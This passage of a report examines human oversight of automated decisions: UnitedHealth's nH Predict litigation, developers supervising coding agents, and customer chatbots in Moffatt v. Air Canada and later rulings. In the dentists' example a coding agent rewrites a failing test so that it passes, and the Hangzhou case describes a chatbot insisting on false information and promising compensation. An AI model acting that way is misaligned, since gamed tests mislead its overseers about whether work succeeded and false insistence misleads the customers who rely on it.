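According to the complaint, about 0.2% of patients appeal. That figure comes from a study of a different kind of insurance, the plans that Americans buy on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, so it is not a reliable rate for Medicare Advantage. If the Medicare Advantage rate were that low, the 90% figure would be almost useless as an estimate.

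Patients who appeal may also differ from those who do not. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, which would make the reversal rate higher than the error rate. But the sickest patients may have the best cases and be least able to pursue them. Appeal decisions are sometimes wrong too. Dolores Millam, a UnitedHealthcare member who broke her leg in 2020, lost her first two appeals before a judge ruled that the insurer should have paid for her whole stay.

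The reversal rate is still a reason for concern. If independent reviewers overturn most of the denials they see, the insurer should have specialists check a random sample of the others, using the same kind of blind review that would suit VioGén's scores.

### What few appeals mean for patients

An appeal helps only the person who brings it. Suppose an insurer wrongly denies 1,000 patients care worth $10,000 each. If 10% appeal and all of them win, the insurer pays $1 million and keeps $9 million. Even though every appeal succeeded, the other 900 patients would have paid for their own care or gone without. The insurer would also have little financial reason to prevent the same mistake from happening again. The complaint alleges that UnitedHealth counts on most patients not appealing, which the company denies.

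The two sides agree on the formal procedure, which has five stages. A patient goes first to the insurer, then twice to an outside body called a quality improvement organisation, then to an administrative law judge, and finally to the Medicare Appeals Council. Walter waited more than a year for a judge to find in her favour, and meanwhile spent her life savings and enrolled in Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes.

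Patients also have to decide whether to appeal before they know much about why their coverage is ending. They receive a short notice shortly before it ends and, according to a footnote in the company's brief, get a detailed explanation only if they appeal. They may never learn about the prediction. Christine Huberty, a lawyer who represents Medicare patients in Wisconsin, told Ross and Herman that she often found the algorithm's report only after filing a legal complaint. NaviHealth said it routinely shared the findings, if not the report itself, with doctors and patients.

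### Denials after 2019

In October 2024 the majority staff of the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *Refusal of Recovery*, a report on how Medicare Advantage insurers handle post-acute care. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), the report's main finding about UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm, was that the company's denial rate for post-acute care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019.

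Unlike the reversal rate, this figure includes denials that nobody appealed. It is consistent with the patients' account, but it doesn't isolate the algorithm's effect, because naviHealth brought in its own staff and training as well as its own software when it took over the reviews in July 2019. Some of the additional denials may also have been correct, given how nursing homes used to bill.

UnitedHealth points out that the Senate report also covers other tools, including a proposed machine-learning tool to flag likely appeals. An insurer could use such a tool to find doubtful denials and correct them early, or to take care only with patients who are likely to appeal.

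### The lawsuit up to September 2026

Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the patients' claims in February 2025 because the federal Medicare Act overrides them. He allowed two to proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith that a contract implies. UnitedHealthcare's plan documents promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions about care. The remaining question is whether the company kept that promise.

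The legal question is narrower than the public argument about the case. The patients could win without the court deciding that any of them needed more care. The company might win by showing that a doctor actually decided each denial, even if coordinators were under pressure to refer patients.

The pressure on staff is still part of the evidence. On 9 March 2026 Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a wide range of documents, including records since November 2017 of how naviHealth evaluated, paid and disciplined coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on post-acute care. She rejected the company's argument that coordinators' records were irrelevant. If a 1% target existed, these records should show it, along with what happened to staff who missed it.

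UnitedHealth must also identify everyone who trained staff to use nH Predict, name the members of its internal AI Review Board, and produce the board's documents on the tool. This information could show whether anyone in the company checked the predictions against patients' needs. But the order does not require the company to disclose the algorithm's source code, data or rules, so the case may reveal how people used nH Predict but not how it calculates.

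The case has since moved slowly. At a hearing on 1 September, the magistrate judge let UnitedHealth amend its answer and gave the patients until 14 October to name their experts, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026). The company had asked to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The doctrine matters here because the patients seek damages for overpaid premiums (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave*, 2026).

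In May, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota gave the patients until 31 December 2026 to ask to sue on behalf of all affected members, and scheduled the case to be ready for trial in December 2027 (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). Both dates may be pushed back because the September hearing reopened the timetable. Members of another insurer, Humana, have brought a similar case over the same tool in Kentucky (*Plaintiffs' First Amended Class Action Complaint*, 2023).

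No court has decided whether nH Predict determined anyone's coverage, whether the 1% target existed, or whether UnitedHealth broke its contracts. The court also has not allowed the patients to represent a wider class. Three plaintiffs who were alive when their lawyers amended the complaint in April 2024 have died, and their estates now continue the case.

### Answers to the five questions

1. Who can change the result? A coordinator can extend a stay on her own authority, and a medical director can extend or end it. The patient's own doctor can only recommend.
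2. With what information? The coordinator deals with the patient and the facility directly. The medical director depends on the file he receives, so a missing therapy note can matter as much as a wrong prediction.
3. In how much time? There are about 16 coordinators for every medical director. The time a doctor has for each patient therefore depends on how many cases coordinators refer, and a target that encourages referrals would reduce it.
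4. Under what incentives? For coordinators, this is the central dispute. For medical directors, the company says that pay did not depend on denials, but pay is only one kind of pressure.
5. With what remedy for the affected person? Millam's daughter made about 100 phone calls and found an agency that took the case for free. By the time of the hearing, her mother had gone home with a bill of almost $40,000. A patient who is confused, or who has no one to make the calls, has the same right of appeal but may never use it.

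### Rules on who may deny care

Medicare's regulations already require a physician or another appropriate health professional to review a request before a Medicare Advantage insurer denies it as medically unnecessary (section 422.566(d)). An April 2023 rule added that the reviewer must have expertise in the kind of care at issue. It also restricted insurers' use of their own criteria where traditional Medicare has settled what it covers.

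In February 2024, the agency that runs Medicare issued guidance applying these rules to algorithms. An insurer may use software to predict a patient's length of stay, but it cannot end care based on the prediction alone and must first reassess the patient's actual condition. The process that the patients allege would violate these rules, but UnitedHealth says its process already complies.

These provisions cover who reviews a denial and by what criteria, but do not mention performance targets for the staff who decide which cases the reviewer sees. A separate Medicare Advantage rule forbids insurers from paying doctors to limit a patient's necessary care. That rule probably would not apply to a nurse's length-of-stay target, because the target is not a payment to a doctor.

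Medicaid's rules for private insurers come closer, because they forbid pay that gives anyone who reviews the use of care an incentive to deny, limit or end necessary treatment. That would cover a coordinator's bonus for short stays, but perhaps not a threat to fire her for long ones. To close the gap, a regulator could ask Medicare Advantage insurers for the targets they set their reviewers, as well as the name of the doctor who signed each denial.

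## Software developers who supervise coding agents

A coding agent is an AI agent that writes and changes software. It reads and edits files, runs commands and tests, and uses the results to choose its next step. In this section, "agent" means a coding agent. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 31% of developers used agents in 2025, and a smaller follow-up in April 2026 in which 59% did.

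A developer who works with a coding agent sets a goal, approves steps along the way, reads the result and is responsible for it, whereas the nurse, the radiologist and the police officer in the earlier cases each judge one output at a time. The developer is both user and overseer. The finished code does not show her everything that could have gone wrong, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in it.

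### One task from request to merged code

Suppose a company sells appointment software to dentists. Since the clocks changed, patients have been getting their reminders an hour late, and a developer asks an agent to fix the fault. She will submit the fix as a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague can review before someone merges it into the company's shared code. Someone needs to pay attention at six points in this task.

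1. Limits: Before starting, the developer decides what the agent may do without asking. She lets it edit files and run tests, but it must ask before running any other command.
2. Plan: The agent proposes to convert the times of all 40,000 stored appointments. She has to notice that only the reminders are wrong and tell it to leave the appointments alone.
3. Permissions: The agent asks to run one command after another. The first 30 are harmless, but the 31st names the live server instead of the test server and would send trial messages to real patients.
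4. Progress: One test keeps failing, so the agent rewrites the test instead of the code. She can see this as it happens only if she is watching.
5. Result: All the tests now pass. She has to read the changed code, including the rewritten test, and understand it well enough to explain it.
6. Second review: A colleague reads the pull request. He sees the new code but not the 31 commands.

She can still correct a bad plan or a weakened test at the end, but she can't take back a message to a patient. She therefore has to check the 31st command before it runs, after 30 requests that she didn't need to check right away.

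### How developers check an agent's work

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. The developers set limits, planned with the agent and reviewed its code afterwards, but they rarely watched it work. They gave agents small tasks that finished quickly, which made watching seem unnecessary.

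Reviewing was harder than the developers expected, because they had not written the code and understood it only superficially. Whenever they asked for a correction, they had to review everything again in case the agent had changed something else. To save effort, they used four shortcuts:

- They assumed that the agent had followed its plan, and checked the plan instead of the code.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
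- They skimmed summaries and lists of changes for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they did not know.

One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He had read every line, but said, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works." In the dentists' example, a developer who relied on passing tests would not notice the test that the agent had rewritten. The interviews cannot show how often such shortcuts let errors through. Of the 17 developers, 12 worked for the same technology company as the researchers.

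Other research is more reassuring. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) draws on 13 field observations and a survey of 99 experienced developers. The developers did not always read the agent's code, but they planned carefully and gave agents only a few tasks at a time. Developers in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) also put much of their effort into planning. Some had several agents each draft a plan, then looked for weak assumptions where the drafts differed.

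### Approval fatigue

People who face one permission request after another may stop paying close attention to what they approve, a problem known as approval fatigue. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. This may be sensible for some actions, such as reading an ordinary file. But developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions this way more often than those who didn't. Heavy users may both approve more freely and come across more incidents, but a single survey cannot establish whether this explains the difference.

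*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published by Anthropic, which makes the agent, describes an experiment on how often people catch a dangerous request. Partway through a coding session with each of 1,053 paid testers, a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the permission requests. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of such commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

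This measures the detection rate directly, which nobody has done for the Spanish police. Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, but that figure alone shows little because most commands are harmless. Users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, so they do object when they have something substantial to judge.

The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at stake, so developers may be more careful with their employer's systems. Anthropic also used the results to justify making "auto mode" the default for several of its plans, which it began to do in August 2026. In this mode, a separate program checks each action and blocks the risky ones, so users see far fewer requests. The program blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment.

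The announcement does not give the program's false override rate, the share of harmless commands it blocks. That rate matters because a program that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones but be useless. Still, the human reviewers did poorly by comparison, stopping only six dangerous commands that the program let through. If both the reviewers and the program had checked every command, they would have caught 89.6% of the dangerous ones, up from 89.0% for the program alone. About 110 dangerous commands would have passed both checks. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

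### Whether experienced users supervise less

Anthropic's usage data suggest that people supervise coding agents differently as they gain experience. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let Claude Code run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while the most experienced users do so in over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, according to Anthropic's report *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). A turn is the agent's work in response to one message.

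These users seem to move from approving each action (being "in the loop") to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed (being "on the loop"). This could improve oversight if they save their attention for moments when something looks wrong, but it could also weaken it. The data do not show whether they interrupt at the right moments or how many errors they miss. Part of the change may be due to settings, because Claude Code originally asked for approval by default and new users may not have known how to change this.

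### The argument that supervision wears down the supervisor

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that supervising agents damages the abilities that supervision requires.

A coding agent produces more plans, commands and code than the developer can follow, and it asks for approval so often that she tires and takes shortcuts. Because the agent does the work, she also gets less practice and gradually loses the knowledge she needs to spot its mistakes, as Bainbridge feared would happen to plant operators. The provider may use her approvals to train the next version. If she approves whatever is fluent and easy to skim, the next version will produce more of it, and its mistakes will be harder to notice.

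This position paper draws on existing research and reports no new experiment. The evidence for fatigue and shortcuts is fairly good, and Anthropic's later experiment adds to it. The evidence for lost skill is thinner, and little of it concerns agents. One early study, for example, measured the brain activity of people who wrote essays with AI. Results among doctors are mixed. The effect on training is an inference, which the paper calls a "potential" feedback loop.

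Fatigue and lost skill call for different remedies. Anthropic's testers got worse within one session and might have recovered after a night's sleep, but someone who has forgotten how to find a fault in code needs practice. To show that supervision causes a lasting loss of skill, researchers would have to follow developers for months and regularly test whether they can find planted errors without an agent's help.

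Mitchell and colleagues answer three opposing views:

- People will adapt, as they did to search engines. The paper replies that a search engine returns documents for its user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that she has to authorise. Agents are also changing too quickly for people to get used to them. The usage data do show users adapting, though not whether they now catch more errors.
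- Better tools will solve the problem. The paper partly agrees, but argues that explanations can mislead people and that no screen design can make up for exhaustion or missing skills. Auto mode is some evidence for the other side, since it helps by asking people less often instead of explaining more. The paper itself recommends automatic checks where no judgment is needed.
- AI will become reliable enough to need no supervision. The paper replies that nobody has demonstrated this, and that training on human approval depends on the same tired people. This seems right for now, because developers have to answer for the agents they use today.

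### Work that feels lighter but may not be

Most of the developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed said that agents had reduced their workload, yet many still found supervision mentally demanding. Dasanayake, Mandić and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Relief*, got similar answers from 44 software practitioners in nine organisations. The practitioners saved time but spent effort giving the AI context and checking and correcting its output. The researchers could not determine whether total mental workload had gone up or down.

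People may not be able to tell how hard their minds are working. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, White, Rose and colleagues (2026) asked 20 computer science students to read short pieces of code, sometimes with an AI chat assistant and sometimes without. Every three to five seconds, a small motor buzzed against the student's arm or shoulder, and the student pressed a button in response. People respond more slowly when their minds are busier.

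The students responded 11.2% more slowly with the assistant, and were still 6.9% slower in a quiz afterwards without it. Yet they rated their workload about the same with and without the assistant, and it did not measurably improve their understanding of the code. Surveys in which developers rate their own workload may therefore miss some of the effort.

The experiment is only weak evidence about professional developers. The students were novices, half of them rarely or never used such AI tools, and no piece of code was much longer than 70 lines. They were also asking a chat assistant for help, not supervising an agent. Some of the extra effort may have come from switching between two windows. *Human Oversight and Overload* (2026) describes longer-term "AI fatigue" that can end in burnout, but supports this partly with blog posts and magazine articles. Better evidence is needed because Claude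 Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, according to Anthropic.

### A company that asked for twice the output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers at the company and their 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

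Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate how much of this rise came from AI, He and colleagues used difference-in-differences, the method from the call-centre study. Their main estimate is that AI, at the level of use in April 2026, raised pull requests by 46%. Two stricter methods gave average gains of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers think these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

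The number of pull requests at the company grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, partly because more developers were contributing. The number of human reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The table applies the study's percentages to a starting volume of 100 pull requests.

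| Pull requests | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 310 |
| A human reviewed and commented | 39 | about 65 |
| A human approved without comment | 50 | about 145 |
| No human reviewed | 11 | about 100 |

Human reviewers commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that no human looked at grew about ninefold. Most of the extra human reviews were approvals without comment, which don't show how carefully the reviewer read the code, or whether they read it at all.

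### What flat merge and revert rates can show

The share of pull requests that reverted, or undid, an earlier change fell slightly, whereas it should have risen if less human review had let in many more faults. The share that developers merged stayed roughly level, drifting from 91% to 85%. These results, according to He and colleagues, are evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

The result is good news for automated review, but a steady revert rate at three times the volume still means more faulty changes in total. Developers also revert a change only when someone notices a fault and undoing the change is the easiest remedy. Code that works today but that nobody understands may cause trouble a year later. Reviewers also read each other's code to learn how the system works, and the revert rate doesn't measure the loss of that knowledge. A flat merge rate is weak evidence too when software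 has taken over part of the decision to merge.

The company was unusually favourable to AI and put no limit on spending, so the productivity gain is probably larger than most firms would see. Reviewers elsewhere are under pressure too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run AI projects. Reviewers there checked pull requests made with AI less often than other pull requests, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for pull requests made with AI, and to 46% for the rest.

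Reviewers may pay at least as much attention to an agent's code as to a colleague's. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments on average than those written by people. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI-written changes drew about 9% more comments than other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month. Reviewers are more likely to pay less attention to all code as its volume rises than to neglect agents' code in particular.

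Outsiders can be affected too, such as the volunteers who maintain open-source software and receive contributions from agents they never agreed to deal with.

### What organisations can do

The basic constraint is simple:

*careful reviews per week* = *reviewers* × *hours each* ÷ *hours per review*.

In a hypothetical team, four reviewers each have five hours a week for reviews, and a careful review takes half an hour, so together they can review 40 changes a week. If agents raise the team's output to 100 changes a week, even conscientious reviewers can either read 40 carefully and leave 60 unreviewed, or spend 12 minutes on each.

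One common response is to require a senior developer to sign off on every change an agent makes. If a team's only senior developer has five hours to review 100 changes, she has three minutes for each. Senior sign-off makes more sense for a few risky changes, such as those that affect payments or patient records. Mitchell and colleagues recommend a second human check for consequential actions, but do not test it.

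Limiting the volume of work addresses the problem directly. The team could stop submitting changes once 40 are waiting, or each developer could give agents only a few tasks at a time, as the experienced developers chose to do. Either limit gives up some of the speed for which the company bought the agents. Without proposing a cap, He and colleagues advise companies to set targets for the coverage and depth of review alongside output, and to decide in advance which changes can go through without a human.

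Mitchell and colleagues also propose enforced breaks, rotation between tasks with and without AI, and regular practice without it. The fall in detection after 50 requests gives some reason to expect breaks to help, but Anthropic's experiment did not test whether people recovered. Planting known errors in an agent's output would show whether reviewers still catch them, but the paper warns that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which managers could also use to judge performance.

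One of the few field tests of a response comes from outside software development. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI learning assistant's conversations with students. The tutors found the work repetitive and could not tell whether their corrections mattered. A filter for choosing conversations made the work more stimulating, and a way to share cases with other tutors gave them a sense of community. They still did not know whether they were making a difference, because the lecturer used their feedback to update the assistant only once. The study examined what the work was like for the tutors, not how many errors they caught.

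The most promising response may be to reduce how often a lapse of attention can do lasting harm. When Wu and colleagues asked what would make developers give agents more autonomy, respondents wanted agents that are bounded, observable or reversible in more than half of the answers. If the dentists' software company gave its agent no access to the live server, the 31st command would fail, however tired the developer was.

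### Answers to the five questions

1. Who can change the result? The developer can refuse any action, stop the agent or throw its code away. After the merge she can undo the code, but not a leaked password or a message to a patient.
2. With what information? She can read the code and a record of the agent's actions, which is more than most overseers get. But there is a great deal of it, and the agent's own explanation of what it did may be wrong.
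3. In how much time? The agent waits for an answer to each request, so the pressure comes from everything else she has to finish. At the company that doubled its output, the median reviewer still wrote comments in only about three reviews a month.
4. Under what incentives? A target for merged pull requests rewards the developer for submitting more and the reviewer for approving quickly. It gives no credit for a fault that someone prevented.
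5. With what remedy for the affected person? A patient who misses an appointment can complain to the dentist, who can report a fault to the software company. Neither of them knows that an agent wrote the code or whether anyone read it, and the complaint helps only if it reaches a developer who understands the code well enough to fix it.

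## Customers who get answers straight from a chatbot

When a company lets a chatbot answer its customers directly, no employee reads the answer before the customer acts on it. The person affected by the answer therefore also has to check it. In other settings, a call-centre agent can discard a bad draft, and a reviewer can catch a developer's mistake before the code goes live. Nobody trains or pays customers to check answers, and they usually ask because they don't know the answer themselves.

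### A bereavement fare

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, concerns a chatbot's answer about bereavement fares. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. According to the chatbot, a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to another page on the site, which ruled out claims after travel.

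Moffatt also phoned the airline that day, and an employee said the reduced fare would be about 380 Canadian dollars each way. The tribunal had no evidence that the employee mentioned claiming it afterwards. The chatbot had already answered that question, so Moffatt may have seen no reason to ask again.

Moffatt paid $794.98 to fly out and $845.38 to fly back, and applied for the refund on 17 November. In February 2023, after weeks of emails, Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Air Canada still did not pay the refund, but its representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot.

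### The tribunal's reasoning

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, interpreted this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and his interpretation is often quoted as the airline's argument. He called the argument "a remarkable submission" and said the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, so the airline was responsible for its answers as it was for any other page.

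Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its information was wrong or misleading, that it had been careless, that relying on the information was reasonable, and that doing so caused a loss. The airline's best argument was that relying on the chatbot was unreasonable because the correct rule was on a page one click away. Rivers answered that Air Canada had not explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another.

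He awarded $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees. By his own method, the damages should have been $20 higher. He changed Moffatt's correct total for the two tickets from $1,640.36 to $1,630.36, and made another $10 error in working out the reduced outbound fare.

The decision is a limited guide to other cases. A small-claims ruling does not bind courts elsewhere. Air Canada claimed that its contract terms protected it but never gave Rivers a copy of them, so he did not have to decide whether such terms could shield a company from liability. The airline also did not say whether its chatbot was a language model or an older program with scripted answers.

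### Later rulings in Germany and China

The Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany went further on 12 May 2026, when it ruled against the cosmetic-treatment company Aesthetify over false answers from its chatbot. The company's two managing directors work as doctors under the names Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. When asked whether they were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, the chatbot answered yes and offered an appointment. Neither had completed any specialist training, and two of the specialist titles the chatbot gave them do not exist. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer association that brought the case, has published the judgment.

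Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that an outside firm had built it, and that its training material contained no false claims about the directors' qualifications. The judges considered the answers the company's own commercial conduct because Aesthetify had chosen to use the chatbot and could control it. It had shown this control after the association complained, when it had the chatbot reprogrammed to give neutral answers about specialist titles and to filter out the word. The judges also said that patients were bound to ask about qualifications, so the company should have prepared for the question before launch. They did not decide what would happen if a user provoked a false answer with a leading question.

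DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes the ruling as consistent with *Moffatt*. The remedy was different. Moffatt had to prove a personal loss, while the German association won an order that protects everyone who uses the chatbot, without having to show that any patient had been injured. The company faces a fine of up to €250,000 if it breaks the order. The judgment was not final in June 2026 because the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

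Two weeks after the Hamm decision, a regional court in Munich held Google liable for false statements about companies in the AI summaries above its search results (LG München I, 2026). The court treated the summaries as Google's own content. *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026) recounts Google's argument that users know AI makes mistakes and can check the sources. But the summaries had linked two publishers to scams, a connection that appeared in none of the cited sources. The case concerned harm to the companies described, so it is less direct evidence of how courts will treat customer service.

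By contrast, China's Hangzhou Internet Court ruled in favour of a chatbot's provider in December 2025. A Mr Liang had asked the general-purpose chatbot about university admissions and received false information about a campus. When he objected, it generated replies insisting that the information was correct, promising him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and suggesting that he sue in that court. He sued for 9,999 yuan. According to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), the court found that the provider had taken the industry's usual precautions and displayed clear warnings, that Liang could not reasonably rely on the promise, and that he had suffered no actual harm.

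Much of the difference comes from the facts of the cases. An airline knows its refund policy and can test its chatbot on it, while the provider of a general chatbot cannot check answers on every subject in advance. But the courts also disagreed about customers' trust in AI. The Hangzhou court considered it unreasonable to rely on the promise because AI is known to be unreliable. The judges in Hamm said that many consumers particularly trust a computer's answer because they think machines make fewer mistakes than people.

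Courts elsewhere have mostly not tested the question. In *AI chatbots and corporate liability*, Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha found no reported South African case but expect courts there to find *Moffatt* persuasive. Legal 500's *Deploying Chatbots, Don’t Overlook The Legal Risks* (2026) makes a similar prediction for England but warns that nobody yet knows which disclaimers will work.

### Whether customers can check the answers

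The Hamm judges cited no study for their view of consumers, and Aesthetify offered no evidence that people check. Research on search engines gives some indication of how often they do. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked on a source in Google's AI summary in about 1% of visits to pages with a summary. Someone about to spend $1,600 on flights may well be more careful than someone looking up a recipe. But a customer who does click may find two conflicting pages and have no way to tell which one the company will honour.

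A general warning that AI can make mistakes does not help a customer much, because it appears beside right and wrong answers alike. If 2% of answers are wrong, a customer who takes the warning seriously has to check 50 answers, on average, to find one error. If she has to check every answer against the policy, she has little reason to use the chatbot. Suppose instead that customers notice one in ten of the wrong answers before acting on them. Out of 100,000 answers, 2,000 are wrong and customers act on 1,800 of those.

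A warning tied to a particular answer is more promising. In a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions with an AI's help. They agreed with the AI less often, and got more questions right, when it expressed uncertainty in phrases such as "I'm not sure, but". This only works if the system expresses uncertainty when it is likely to be wrong, whereas Liang's chatbot insisted on its mistake.

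A customer can also lose out without receiving any false information. Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* points out that a message to a chatbot may start a legal process. For example, a bank customer might write that she disputes a payment. If the chatbot explains the dispute policy correctly but does not forward her message, she may believe she has complained and miss the deadline. Checking the chatbot's answer would not reveal that it had failed to forward her message.

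### The case for direct service

Customers still have good reasons to want a chatbot. It answers at night and without a queue, and many questions are simple, such as when a parcel will arrive. Employees make mistakes too, so a chatbot should be compared with the staff customers would otherwise reach. Once a company finds an error in a chatbot, it can fix it for everyone at once, whereas retraining hundreds of agents takes time. Until the company fixes the error, every customer who asks the same question may get the same wrong answer.

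Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, has made some of the strongest claims for chatbots that answer customers directly. In February 2024 it announced that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million chats in its first month, two-thirds of the total, and resolved them in under two minutes on average, as Customer Experience Dive reports. Klarna estimated that the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents and would raise that year's profit by $40 million, according to EMARKETER's *Klarna backtracks AI customer service plans*.

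If the first month's volume had continued all year, the $40 million saving would have come to about $1.45 per chat. Suppose one chat in 1,000 leads a customer to lose $500. The average loss is then 50 cents per chat, so the company could compensate all of those customers and still keep most of the saving. But if only one in ten of them claims compensation, the company pays 5 cents per chat and its customers bear the other 45. Letting a chatbot answer customers directly can therefore be worthwhile overall and still be unfair to the people it misinforms.

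### What Klarna changed

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost, which resulted in "lower quality". He now wanted customers to know that "there will be always a human if you want", as quoted in PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*.

Klarna's figure of 700 agents was an estimate of the work its assistant did, not a count of people it dismissed and then had to rehire. Its workforce had shrunk from 5,000 to 3,800 in a year because it did not replace people who left, according to Finextra's *Klarna takes foot off AI gas*. Other companies employed most of the people who answered its customers. Klarna's new plan was a pilot in which remote workers would log in when they chose, and Siemiatkowski hoped they would eventually replace the few thousand outsourced agents.

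A Klarna spokesperson told Customer Experience Dive that the chatbot still handled two-thirds of inquiries. March (2025), in *Klarna Isn't Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*, reported that Siemiatkowski had since clarified his remarks. Klarna had changed its promise about the remaining third of inquiries and its plans for who would fulfill that promise.

The spokesperson also said that response times had improved by 82% since launch and that repeat issues had fallen by 25%. These look like the launch figures. In February 2024, Klarna reported that resolution time had fallen from 11 minutes to under 2, a drop of 82%, and that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%. If the spokesperson was repeating those figures, they cannot show whether quality held up over the following year, which is what Siemiatkowski had questioned.

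Klarna's figures don't measure how often the assistant was right. A customer who believes a wrong answer ends the chat quickly and has no reason to come back until the mistake causes her a problem. Moffatt's chat with Air Canada would probably have counted as a success by these measures on the day it took place.

### The Commonwealth Bank and the work that is left

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union said that calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank apologised and reversed the cuts, admitting that it had not adequately considered everything relevant to the decision.

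Even the bank's own figure of 2,000 calls a week seems too small to justify the cuts. If each agent takes 30 calls a day, about 13 people could handle that many.

Companies can easily make this mistake because chatbots handle the quick questions first. Suppose 67 of 100 inquiries are simple and take an agent 3 minutes each, and the other 33 are difficult and take 20 minutes each.

| | Before the chatbot | After it takes the simple inquiries |
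|---|---|---|
| Inquiries for staff | 100 | 33 |
| Total staff time | 861 minutes | 660 minutes |
| Average time per inquiry | 8.6 minutes | 20 minutes |

The chatbot handles two-thirds of the inquiries but saves only 23% of the work. If a company then cuts two-thirds of its agents, the remaining agents have 287 minutes to do 660 minutes of work. Customers with difficult problems wait longer. The agents' average time per inquiry also rises, which makes them look much slower, although each inquiry takes as long as before. If the company keeps its old target for average time, agents can meet it only by hurrying the customers who most need help.

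Such a workload is also stressful, as the labour researcher Sean O'Brady reported about call centres. Alibaba's second trial suggests that frustrated customers get worse help when a person finally takes over.

### Rules on disclosure and on reaching a person

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to design systems that deal directly with people so that those people learn, by the start of the first interaction, that they are dealing with AI. The duty does not apply where this is obvious to a reasonably observant person.

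Disclosure prevents one kind of deception, but it would not have helped Moffatt, who does not seem to have mistaken the chatbot for an employee. It could even weaken a customer's position. In Hangzhou, the provider's defence relied partly on notices that the content came from AI and might be wrong. If other courts followed that reasoning in customer service cases, a company could meet its duty to inform customers and then use the same notice to argue that they should have known the answer might be wrong.

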